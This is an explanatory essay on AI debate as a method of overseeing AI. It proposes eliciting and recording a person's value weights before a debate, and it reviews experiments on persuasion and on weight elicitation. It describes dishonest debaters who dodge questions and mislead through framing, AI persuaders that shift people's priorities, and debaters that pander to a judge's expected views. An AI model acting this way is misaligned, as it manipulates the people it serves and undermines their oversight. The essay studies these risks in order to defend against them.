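# Recording a Person's Value Weights Before an AI Debate

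## AI debate when the judge's own values decide the answer

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work a person cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, hoping it would let people train systems that know far more than they do. Researchers have mostly tried it on questions with a known right answer, such as physics puzzles and detective stories. But many of the questions people want help with have no such answer. For example, which job someone should take depends partly on what they care about. If that person is also the judge, a debater can win either by informing them or by changing what they care about. One possible defence is to record the person's priorities before the debate and score the arguments against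 that record.

### The game and its central claim

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge, who is told, for example, to reward whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to win as often as it can.

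Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater who lies faces an opponent with a strong incentive to expose the lie, and the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They compare debate with the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move was good by looking at the board, but can watch two champions play on from there and count the score at the end. A debate likewise follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, the path they chose is evidence about the branches they didn't explore.

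Irving and colleagues accept that whether lying is harder has to be tested by experiment. Their own test used an image classifier as the judge and involved no people. The classifier saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of games if the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and 74.4% if the liar could change its claim during the game.

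Debate has had mixed results with human judges. Human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) got better at assessing claims about COVID-19 after a debate, by up to 15.2% if they held mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% if they were sceptics who had started out wrong. Debate worked less well in the 2019 OpenAI experiments that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, where human debaters argued over physics problems. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and often framed the problem in a misleading way and then made only true statements within that frame. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time and concluded that free-form debate wouldn't achieve this.

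*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test. In it, 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side's speeches used a rhetorical trick such as padding, needless jargon or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether that side's suspect was guilty or innocent. Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure is for tricks chosen because they seemed likely to work, but a debater trained to win would choose them the same way.

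### A holiday with no answer key

In all of these experiments, somebody knew the right answer, whether it was a digit, a point of physics or a suspect. Irving and colleagues explain debate with a different kind of question, which is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Irving and colleagues argue that if the judge can rank pairs of destinations, even a two-round debate finds the best one, because Bob can beat any inferior suggestion by naming a better place.

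The judge can't rank Alaska against Bali without some view of how much warmth matters compared with cost or a long flight, and no travel guide contains that view. The passport exchange doesn't address it, but a debate could easily turn to the judge's own preferences. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for psychologists and other social scientists to help test debate, includes a version in which one debater calls Bali far too hot and the other answers that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. A diagram of further possible moves includes the claims that the judge hates jet lag and that there are "no larger considerations". The latter is a claim about how much different considerations should count.

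The mathematics makes the same assumption. Irving and colleagues write a two-step debate as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that Alice wins on question q if she can find a statement x such that the judge H says yes whatever reply y Bob makes. With more rounds, a judge who can do only quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. Here H is a fixed procedure. The notation still allows for a persuadable person, since H can be the function that maps a transcript to that person's verdict. But the formula then identifies the answer that a skilled debater can get the person to accept by any means, including changing the person's priorities, which is not what someone asking for holiday advice wants to know.

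A judge's values can decide a debate even when the question has nothing to do with them. The forum post *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* describes a hypothetical debate about 2 + 2. One debater says 4. The other ignores the sum and offers a plan that, by the judge's own values, would do the world enormous good. A judge who cares about the world may well declare the second debater the winner.

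### Three things a debate can change

Suppose a person has two job offers that differ in three ways they care about, called attributes. Each job gets a score from 0 to 100 on each attribute. Each attribute also gets a value weight, a number for how much a stated improvement on it matters compared with stated improvements on the others. The weights sum to 1.

| Attribute | Value weight | Job A | Job B |
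|---|---|---|---|
| Time with family | 0.5 | 30 | 80 |
| Interest of the work | 0.3 | 70 | 40 |
| Pay | 0.2 | 90 | 40 |
| Weighted total | 1.0 | 54 | 60 |

On the pay scale, £40,000 scores 0 and £60,000 scores 100, so Job A's £58,000 scores 90 and Job B's £48,000 scores 40. The total for Job A is 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 90 = 54. For Job B it is 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 40 = 60. By these weights, the person should take Job B.

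A debate can change the person's beliefs about facts. Suppose the debater for Job B points out that £4,000 of Job A's salary is a bonus the firm pays only in good years. Job A's guaranteed pay is then £54,000, which lowers its pay score to 70 and its total to 50.

Debate can also change beliefs about how well an option serves an attribute. Both debaters may agree that Job B finishes at four and puts its staff on call every other weekend, but disagree about how much family time that leaves. If the debater for Job A persuades the judge that Job B's family time score should be 60 instead of 80, Job B's total falls to 50 and Job A wins by four points. This is a legitimate way to win, and it leaves the judge's weights unchanged.

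The debater for Job A can instead say nothing about either job and talk about money, describing how financial security helps a family and how parents come to regret the years when money was short. If the speech moves 0.1 of weight from family time to pay, Job A wins 60 to 56. A shift of 0.06 is enough for a tie. This is preference shaping, which means changing what a person wants or gives weight to, rather than what they believe about the options.

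The contract states the salary. If a debater lies about it and the judge believes the lie, the judge is wrong, and the first payslip will show it. The family-time score is less clear-cut, and sensible people could disagree about it. But if the person defined 0 and 100 before the debate, the lost weekends can be scored against that standard, and a mistaken score stays mistaken however convinced the judge is. A weight has no such standard to be checked against. If the person leaves the debate giving pay a weight of 0.3, then that is now the person's weight for pay. "Pay matters more to you than you think" may be false when the debater says it and true ten minutes later, because hearing it persuaded the person. The claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute doesn't help much here. The opposing debater can't refute the statement with facts about the outside world, and the best available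 rebuttal is some evidence of what the person thought earlier.

A serious objection to trusting weights recorded before a debate is that they may only approximate a person's deeper values, in which case a weight can be wrong and a debate can correct it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* leans toward this view. It defines human values as whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", and suggests that asking for a preference in light of an argument may get a more accurate answer than asking without one. But nobody can check what a person would want after ideal reflection, and the same article doubts that the idea is well defined for actual humans. A judge in the middle of a debate therefore can't use it to tell whether an argument is correcting their weights or merely persuading them.

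In *AI safety via debate*, Irving and colleagues worry more about judges who won't change their minds at all, and ask whether argument can shift people from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. A real drawback of recording weights is that it makes such a judge more stubborn.

### Elicit, record, debate, score

The procedure has four steps:

1. **Elicit.** Before hearing either debater, the person names the attributes, sets a range for each and gives the weights.
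2. **Record.** Someone writes all of this down, and the debaters cannot alter it.
3. **Debate.** The two AI systems argue about the facts and about how well each option does on each attribute.
4. **Score.** The judge turns the arguments into attribute scores, and the recorded weights turn those scores into totals.

In the job example, the debater for Job A can still win with the point about on-call weekends, but the speech about security has no effect unless it contains some fact about the jobs. The digit experiment is a loose precedent, because the honest debater did much better once the liar had to commit to an answer, although here the judge makes the commitment instead of the debaters.

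This method combines older ideas. The weights and ranges come from decision analysis, the study of how to break down hard choices. Hiring researchers have examined what happens when evaluators settle their criteria before meeting the candidates. Argumentation theory has formal models of when one argument defeats another. In one of these, the value-based argumentation framework, an attack can fail if the argument under attack serves a value the audience ranks higher.

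Nobody appears to have published a test of the four steps together or proposed them as one procedure, probably partly for practical reasons. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* calls for experiments on value-laden questions to which the experimenters know the true answer, but concedes that knowing it gets harder as the questions depend more on values. Barnes and colleagues also wanted debate questions to have one clearly right answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) did test debate on subjective questions, with an AI system as the judge, but there was no accuracy to measure, and the paper leaves measuring judges' prior beliefs to future work. Some research has also moved away from human judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team expects AI systems to do the judging during training,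 while people design the rules and audit the results.

Several recent studies include part of the procedure. The AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) start from a stated prior belief, which they may revise if the debate gives them strong enough reasons. But the experimenters assign that belief, and the judges use it to decide which of two statements is correct. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) uses explicit weights, but language models generate the criteria and set the weights by comparing the criteria in pairs, without using the weights of the person who has to live with the choice. A table of earlier work in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) has a column for explicit weights, where the entry for debate between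 language models is blank.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) focus more on the human side. Their 240 participants ranked three stocks, talked with an AI system that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and then ranked the stocks again. The first ranking records a person's conclusion before the persuasion starts, but not the weights behind it. Rahman and colleagues recommend preparing people before any advocacy begins, for instance by asking them what evidence would justify changing their minds. They also warn that a persuader can use people's prior positions to identify who has the most room to change position.

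The closest thing to a test is the third experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). People first answered a survey about which outcomes they wanted, such as faster AI development or more public trust in AI. Their answers stayed on the screen while a persuader argued for one of three policies, but they didn't have to choose the policy that fit those answers. When the persuader was OpenAI's model o3, people chose its policy in 66% of 41 games. A simple program that chose strictly by the survey answers, given the same information, would have chosen it in 12%. Moore and colleagues think the persuaders were probably changing how people weighed the outcomes. Some of the gap may have other causes, because the program never switched on a tie and the survey recorded only whether people liked, disliked or were indifferent to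 each outcome. Moore and colleagues also had to drop 224 of the experiment's 422 games, a total that includes games with human persuaders, because the person's opening choice didn't fit their own survey answers. The experiment also had no opposing debater.

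## How a conversation with an AI changes what people give weight to

In the job example, moving more than 0.06 of weight from family time to pay reverses the choice. Job A starts 6 points behind Job B overall. It scores 50 points lower on family time, 30 points higher on interest and 50 points higher on pay. If the person moves an amount of weight d from family time to pay, Job A's deficit on family time shrinks by 50d points and its advantage on pay grows by 50d. Its overall lead becomes −6 + 100d, so the jobs tie when d is 0.06.

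At the tie, family time has a weight of 0.44, interest 0.30 and pay 0.26. The person still ranks them in that order, so if they asked themselves what mattered most, they would not notice that the weights had changed.

Other shifts have to be larger to do the same work:

| Weight moved | Job A's lead | Shift that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|
| From family time to pay | −6 + 100d | 0.06 |
| From family time to interest | −6 + 80d | 0.075 |
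| From interest to pay | −6 + 20d | 0.30 |

The last shift would use up all the weight on interest. A debater who wants to win with the smallest shift takes weight from the attribute on which its option does worst and gives it to the one on which its option does best. The shift has to be larger when the other option starts further ahead. If Job B led by 20 points, the debater would have to move 0.20 from family time to pay, which the person would be more likely to notice. So the danger is greatest in close decisions, which are the ones people most want advice on.

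### Emphasis, framing and open argument

The simplest way for an AI to change how much weight a person gives an attribute is to talk about it more than the others. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes someone who asks a chatbot about a better-paid job in another city when their partner would rather stay put. The chatbot can list considerations on both sides, recommend nothing, and still devote most of its words to the career. If every sentence is true, an opposing debater has nothing to refute and can only discuss the other considerations at equal length.

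Framing changes how a fact is described without changing the fact. "Job B pays £48,000" and "Job B costs you £10,000 a year" are both accurate, because Job A pays £10,000 more, but the second encourages the person to see the difference as a loss. *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, 2004) cites work by Tversky and Kahneman in which people's preferences changed when essentially the same options were described differently. Job B's pay score is 40 under either description, so if the wording changes the person's choice, it has probably changed the weight they give to pay.

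A debater can also argue openly that an attribute deserves more weight. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that tried to change people's values, for instance by asking them to think of reasons for holding a named value. The effects were small to medium. One 30-minute exercise meant to make people care more about others produced a change that researchers could still detect four weeks later. Open argument has the best claim to legitimacy of all the routes, because the person can see what the debater is trying to do and can disagree.

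### How the leading option pulls the weights towards it

Weights can also move without anyone arguing about them. In a coherence shift, people change how they rate attributes, or how much importance they give them, in ways that fit the option they already lean towards. Russo, Meloy and Medvec (1998), in *Predecisional distortion of product information*, gave people facts about two made-up brands, one attribute at a time. As soon as one brand was ahead, people read the next fact as more favourable to it than it was. They did this with no earlier preference for either brand, and even when they didn't have to choose. The distortion was about twice as large as the distortion that follows a decision, when people overrate what they have picked. If strong evidence put the other brand ahead, people started distorting facts in its favour.

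The order of the facts therefore matters. In *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, Miller, DeKay and colleagues (2013) had 431 students choose between pairs of risky options, such as two gambles or two treatments for a patient. Everyone given the same pair saw the same five facts. Some students saw a strong point for one option first and a strong point for the other fourth, and the rest saw these two points swapped. Putting an option's strong point first instead of fourth multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 4.6, and a little over half of that effect (on the log-odds scale) came from how students read the later facts. Students distorted the facts less by their fourth decision, but did not stop. In a second experiment, keeping the earlier facts on the screen increased the distortion, apparently because rereading them strengthened the early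 leaning. The same may happen to debate judges, who can normally reread the whole transcript.

Those experiments are about how people interpret facts, which in the job example would affect the attribute scores. Simon and colleagues also measured importance. Their 80 students first rated how much weight they would give to commute, office, holidays and salary, then chose between a job with the better commute and office and one with the better salary and holidays. The experimenters swayed the choice by putting one firm in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial one. A good location is no reason to care more about having a private office. Yet after choosing, the students generally gave more weight to the attributes on which their chosen job was strong and less to those on which it was weak. Salary was the only exception.

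In a second experiment, Simon and colleagues dropped the location trick and asked the students for ratings before they could commit to a job, while they supposedly waited to hear whether one of the firms would be bought. Some ratings of the jobs' features had already shifted. The weights moved less than in the first experiment, and only the shift in the weight for commute was statistically clear.

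In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues tested how long these changes last by repeating the job choice with 28 students and asking for their ratings again a week later. Before they saw the offers, the students gave an average importance of 5.7 out of 8 both to the attributes on which the job they later chose was strong and to those on which it was weak. Just after the decision, the averages were 5.9 for the strong attributes and 4.57 for the weak ones. A week later they were 5.16 and 4.75. Simon and colleagues describe the preference changes as transient, and the ratings of how desirable each feature was did return to their starting level, but the importance of the weak attributes had hardly recovered.

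But value weights are relative, and in relative terms most of the shift did disappear. As a share of the total ratings, the strong attributes went from 0.50 to 0.56 and then back down to 0.52. The students had at first moved about 0.06 of their weight, the amount that produces a tie in the job example, even though nobody had argued with them. This comparison is rough, since a rating out of 8 isn't a value weight and 28 students is a small sample.

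Decisions that depend on values seem especially prone to these shifts. In *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, Lee and Holyoak (2021) asked people to rate snacks before and after choosing between them. The ratings spread further apart when the two snacks had started out close, and when one was more pleasurable and the other more nutritious. The choice between Job A and Job B has both features. The shifts on single attributes were small. Pleasure ratings moved about one point out of 100 in favour of the chosen snack, and nutrition ratings moved half a point, which could have been chance. In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice* (2023), they collected ratings during the choice and found that overall ratings had spread apart before people reported a decision, then moved partly back together afterwards.

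A well-known criticism of this research is that it may mistake noise for change. People's ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives extra information about what they liked all along. A second rating can therefore agree better with the choice than the first did, even if the person hasn't changed. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies designed to rule this out, with 2,191 participants, and still found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.32 to 0.49). However, *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered experiment on decisions under risk that found no effect of merely choosing. Both papers concern how much people like the options. The evidence that weights shift is thinner and comes mostly from students choosing imaginary jobs. But noise doesn't explain it very well, because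 location determined most of the choices in the 2004 experiment, and most of the relative shift in the 2008 experiment disappeared within a week.

A coherence shift favours whichever option is ahead, so it would normally strengthen a lead rather than overturn it. This is a worry in debates because a debater can get ahead through a vivid opening or by speaking first, and the judge's weights may then shift to support that lead. Some experiments have found less distortion when people committed to their priorities beforehand.

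### A chatbot told to take no side

Rahman and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that talking to an AI changes priorities. In each of the three phases of their preregistered experiment, 200 US adults read a real dilemma from an online advice forum, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was about the better-paid job in another city. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old had signed a lease two hours away from his family, who relied on him for rent and for the care of a younger sibling.

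The first and third phases involved no AI. In the second, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The chatbots were instructed to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend an action or advocate any value, and the instructions named no values. The 50 people in the control group instead read a fixed AI-written text, also labelled a "thinking partner", that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

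The questionnaire describes people with various aims and asks how similar the respondent is to each, from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues grouped the answers into openness to change (OC), self-enhancement (SE), which covers achievement and power, conservation (CO), which covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence (ST), which is concern for others. They then calculated a personal-focus score:

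(4 OC + 3 SE) / 7 − (5 CO + 5 ST) / 10

Before calculating the score, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating across all the items, so the score measures priorities. Someone who gives everything a 5 gets the same score as someone who gives everything a 3, because neither puts one value above another. Each phase used a different third of the questionnaire. In an earlier test with a separate group of 100 people, the thirds had given nearly equivalent results.

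All the groups started slightly on the social side of zero. After the conversations, personal focus had risen more than in the control group, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. In standard deviations, these differences are 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to above roughly two-thirds of it. Self-enhancement accounted for most of the change. Participants hardly lowered their raw ratings of concern for others, but those ratings fell relative to their ratings of other values. Value weights work the same way because they have to sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. How much people liked or trusted the chatbot didn't predict whose priorities changed.

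By the third phase, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant. Personal focus had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the chatbot groups and risen by 0.11 in the control group. The control group's rise accounts for about a third of the narrowing between the groups, so the chatbot groups' own return was less complete than the comparison suggests.

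A temporary shift can still affect decisions made before it fades. A debate judge gives the verdict as soon as the debate ends, when such a shift would be largest, and someone who accepts a job that afternoon still has the job when their priorities return to what they were. Rahman and colleagues warn that a profile of someone's values taken right after a conversation with an AI may partly reflect the conversation, and they suggest measuring beforehand as one remedy. This is also the reason for eliciting weights before a debate.

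The participants were advising strangers and had nothing at stake. The experiment involved no debate and no system trying to win one, so the results don't show how far a determined persuader could shift people's values. The questionnaire covers general values, so a rise in self-enhancement can't be converted into an amount of weight moved from family time to pay. Rahman and colleagues didn't score which course of action people recommended, so the shift may not have changed anyone's advice. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the fixed text. Some of the change may have come from the extra thinking, and could be reflection that a good adviser ought to encourage.

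### Persuasion experiments that measured something else

Other recent experiments found larger or longer-lasting effects, but most didn't measure priorities. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured verdicts, despite its title. Its 53 participants rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work, on a scale from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones. For the other four, it talked about something harmless, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

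When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings in the control conversations stayed at about 5.4. Drift could also explain these changes, because the chatbot nearly always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer twice. The control average mixes high and low ratings, so it could stay the same even if both drifted towards the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

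The chatbot in this experiment was trying to persuade, which may be the whole reason these changes lasted when the shift in priorities was gone by the next task. People may also have remembered the view they had reached, since Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight acts again. Someone can change their verdict on the manager without changing how much they care about fairness compared with family loyalty. Ratings of how much punishment the acts deserved moved much less consistently, which is a little surprising if the participants' underlying values had changed, though Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot was only trying to change the immorality ratings.

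They also conclude that people were largely unaware of the influence, because participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one. That's weak evidence, since people can notice an attempt to persuade them without finding it especially convincing. But noticing the attempt may not protect them much. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which slanted AI writing assistants changed people's attitudes to social issues even after an explicit warning about the slant. If warnings do so little, a defence that doesn't depend on the judge staying alert looks better.

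The largest of these experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), measured attitudes in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the paper's first study, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. They also raised it by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. Among people who started out opposed to the policy, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans.

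An attitude to a policy is like the weighted total for a job. It can rise because the person has learned something about the policy, or because they now care more about what the policy achieves, and you can't tell which from a single rating. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI advantage to the quantity of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, while the elite debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Much of the effect therefore probably came from changes in people's beliefs, which recording their weights would not and should not prevent. However, giving someone many facts about one attribute also emphasizes that attribute.

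Changes in behaviour are ambiguous in the same way. In the last study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on measures of behaviour such as switching a donation to a different charity. Someone might give more because they now believe the charity works well, or because they now care more about children far away.

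### Whether opposed debaters cancel each other out

All of these people heard from only one AI system. A debate has two, and if they push a person's weights equally hard in opposite directions, the weights should end up roughly where they began. The two effects wouldn't have to cancel exactly, because Job B still comes out ahead as long as the net shift in weight from family time to pay stays below 0.06.

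Debate removes one source of imbalance. The advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found came from saying more, and the rules of a debate can give both sides the same number of words. Even then, one side may influence people more than the other. The three chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested came from different companies, but they all moved people in the same direction. If two debaters share a tendency like that, assigning them opposite answers won't necessarily cancel it, because the tendency doesn't come from the side they are on.

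In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four AI models argued in pairs over 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions with no right answer, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. The experiment recorded which side the judge picked but not what the judge gave weight to, so it can't show whether any weights moved. It does show that such debates can be uneven, since OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of the time. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings. Designers can avoid this by having both sides submit their statements at once.

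Even a debate between two copies of the same model would have another imbalance. Before the debates, Carro and colleagues asked each model for its own view several times and kept only the questions on which every model's answer stayed the same when the question was reworded. All four models were more persuasive when arguing for the side that matched their earlier answer. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That is encouraging for questions of fact, because a capable model's belief is probably correct. It is much less encouraging when the question is what a particular person should do with their life, because the side the model prefers starts with an advantage even though the model's preference has no authority over the person's.

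The two systems in a debate can also agree from the start. When Carro and colleagues described the judge's character and let the models choose a side, the models often argued for the view the judge seemed likely to hold instead of their own. If both systems can pick their own answers, both might give the one the judge already wants to hear.

One result suggests that adding an opponent makes a judge's answer depend less on who is arguing. Carro and colleagues put each question to the judge many times, with different debaters on each side. When a single model argued without an opponent, the judge agreed with its own most common answer 77.7% of the time. With two debaters, the figure was about 85%. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs explain much of this stability. The judge was also an AI instructed to be objective, which makes it a poor stand-in for a person whose own job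 is at stake. Even if two debaters partly cancel each other's influence, what remains may change a close decision. If one debater moves 0.17 of the person's weight from family time to pay and the other moves 0.10 back, the remaining 0.07 is enough to put Job A ahead.

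## Eliciting and recording the weights

If a net shift of 0.07 can change the choice between the two jobs, an error of 0.07 in the recorded weights can too. Scoring arguments against those weights therefore protects the person only if the weights were roughly right when they were recorded. Decision analysts have asked people for weights since the 1970s and know a good deal about the errors in their answers.

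### Swing weighting

Swing weighting is the most popular way to elicit weights, according to Morton (2017) in *Multiattribute value elicitation*. A swing is an improvement on one attribute from the bottom of its range to the top, so the person must first say what the bottom and top are. For pay, they are £40,000 and £60,000. For family time, 0 might mean getting home after the children's bedtime and working most weekends, and 100 might mean being home by four with every weekend free. For interest, 0 might mean routine work all day, and 100 might mean work the person would happily do unpaid.

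The person then imagines a job at the bottom of all three ranges, which pays £40,000 for dull work that keeps them away from home. They rank the attributes by how much they would want to raise each one to the top of its range. Suppose they pick family time, then interest, then pay. The improvement in family time gets 100 points, and they rate the other two against it. If going from dull work to absorbing work is worth 60% as much as getting their evenings and weekends back, it gets 60 points. If an extra £20,000 is worth 40% as much, it gets 40. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for family time, 0.3 for interest and 0.2 for pay.

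Morton asks a buyer to imagine a fairy godmother who offers to improve a terrible house but doesn't know how many wishes she can grant, so the buyer has to put the wishes in order. Medical researchers ask patients much the same question. *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* describes a version in which patients rank the swings and then either rate each one or divide a fixed number of points among them.

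The person can check their answers by converting the weights into prices. On the pay scale, £1,000 is 5 points, which at a weight of 0.2 adds 1 point to a job's total. A 10-point improvement in family time adds 5 points to the total, so these weights imply the person would give up £5,000 a year for it. If they wouldn't, at least one of their earlier answers was wrong.

Adding up weighted scores also assumes that an improvement on one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. But extra pay may do little for someone who never has a free day to spend it. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, observes that the assumption often doesn't hold and that analysts usually don't check it. Morton gives the example of a buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but has little use for both. In that case, the remedy is to replace the two attributes with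 one, such as places to exercise.

### Other ways to ask

The quickest alternative is direct rating, in which the person says how important each attribute is. In the decision-support program Web-HIPRE, users type in the weights or set them with a slider, and the program rescales them to sum to 1. Morton considers bare questions about importance meaningless, even though people answer them readily. Pöyhönen gives the example of someone who says salary is their most important goal in choosing a job but still wouldn't take an otherwise worse job for an extra 10 Finnish marks. The importance of salary depends on the amount of salary in question, and in direct rating the person has to guess that amount.

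In a trade-off question, the person compares two imaginary jobs instead of giving percentages. The jobs are equally interesting, but one pays £60,000 and scores 0 on family time, while the other pays £40,000 and scores 100. Someone with the weights above prefers the second. The interviewer then lowers the second job's family-time score until the person can't choose between them. If that happens at 40, the full swing in pay is worth 40% of the full swing in family time, which is the answer that swing weighting gave. Trade-off questions are harder to answer, but they are closer to the decisions people face.

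In pairwise comparison, people judge attributes two at a time. Users of the Analytic Hierarchy Process say how many times more important one attribute is than another, on a scale from 1 to 9, or choose a phrase that stands for one of those numbers. With the MACBETH software, which Morton describes, people use words to rate the difference in value between two swings, from "very weak" to "extreme". The program then finds weights that fit the answers and flags any answers that contradict each other. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between whole options instead of comparing attributes, and researchers work out which weights would best explain the choices.

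### Why a weight needs a range

Suppose a recruiter mentions a third job at £95,000, and the person widens the pay range to £40,000 to £100,000 to include it. The swing in pay is now £60,000 instead of £20,000. If every extra £1,000 matters equally to the person, the new swing matters three times as much as the old one, so pay should get 120 points instead of 40. The total is now 280 points, and the weights become about 0.36 for family time, 0.21 for interest and 0.43 for pay. Pay has gone from the lowest weight to the highest, although the person cares about money as much as before.

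The table compares the original record with a wider pay range and with a narrower one that runs only from £48,000 to £58,000, the two salaries on offer. The last column converts Job B's lead into salary.

| Pay range | Weights: family, interest, pay | Job A | Job B | Job B's lead | Lead as salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40,000 to £60,000 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 54 | 60 | 6 | £6,000 |
| £40,000 to £100,000, weights adjusted | 0.36, 0.21, 0.43 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 4.3 | £6,000 |
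| £40,000 to £100,000, weights unchanged | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 42 | 54.7 | 12.7 | £38,000 |
| £48,000 to £58,000, weights adjusted | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 51.1 | 57.8 | 6.7 | £6,000 |
| £48,000 to £58,000, weights unchanged | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 56 | 52 | −4 | −£2,000 |

If the person adjusts the weights correctly when the range changes, Job B's lead is worth £6,000 a year on any range. If they leave the weights alone, widening the range increases the lead to 12.7 points, although neither job has changed, and narrowing it makes Job A win. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns more generally that, with fixed weights, the ranking of the options depends on the scoring scales.

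People are bad at making this adjustment themselves. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, participants changed their weights too little when the ranges changed, under both methods tested. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) puts the typical adjustment in that research at about half what the theory requires. In the job example, someone who made half the required adjustment would give Job B a lead of 8.5 points on the wide range, twice what it should be, and 1.3 points on the narrow range instead of 6.7.

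Researchers use an index to measure how fully people adjust their weights to the ranges, from 0 for no adjustment to 1 for full adjustment. Monat cites a comparison by Fischer in which direct rating scored 0.12, swing weighting 0.62 and trade-off questions between 0.63 and 0.78. This is a strong reason not to use direct rating for the record, because its weights hardly depend on the ranges recorded beside them.

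Monat concludes that people can't think in narrow ranges and shouldn't have to. In his car-buying example, price has a weight of 0.7 and the three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the scale runs only from the lowest price to the highest, the cheapest car wins easily, even though it saves at most $200 and is no better than the others in any other respect. Monat would set the ends of each scale at the best and worst the buyer can imagine, and then use ordinary importance ratings. Such ranges are useful for a debate because the person can fix them before knowing what the options are. The importance ratings are riskier, because they work only if the range people have in mind when they call something important matches the range on the scale. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges* found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than the others.

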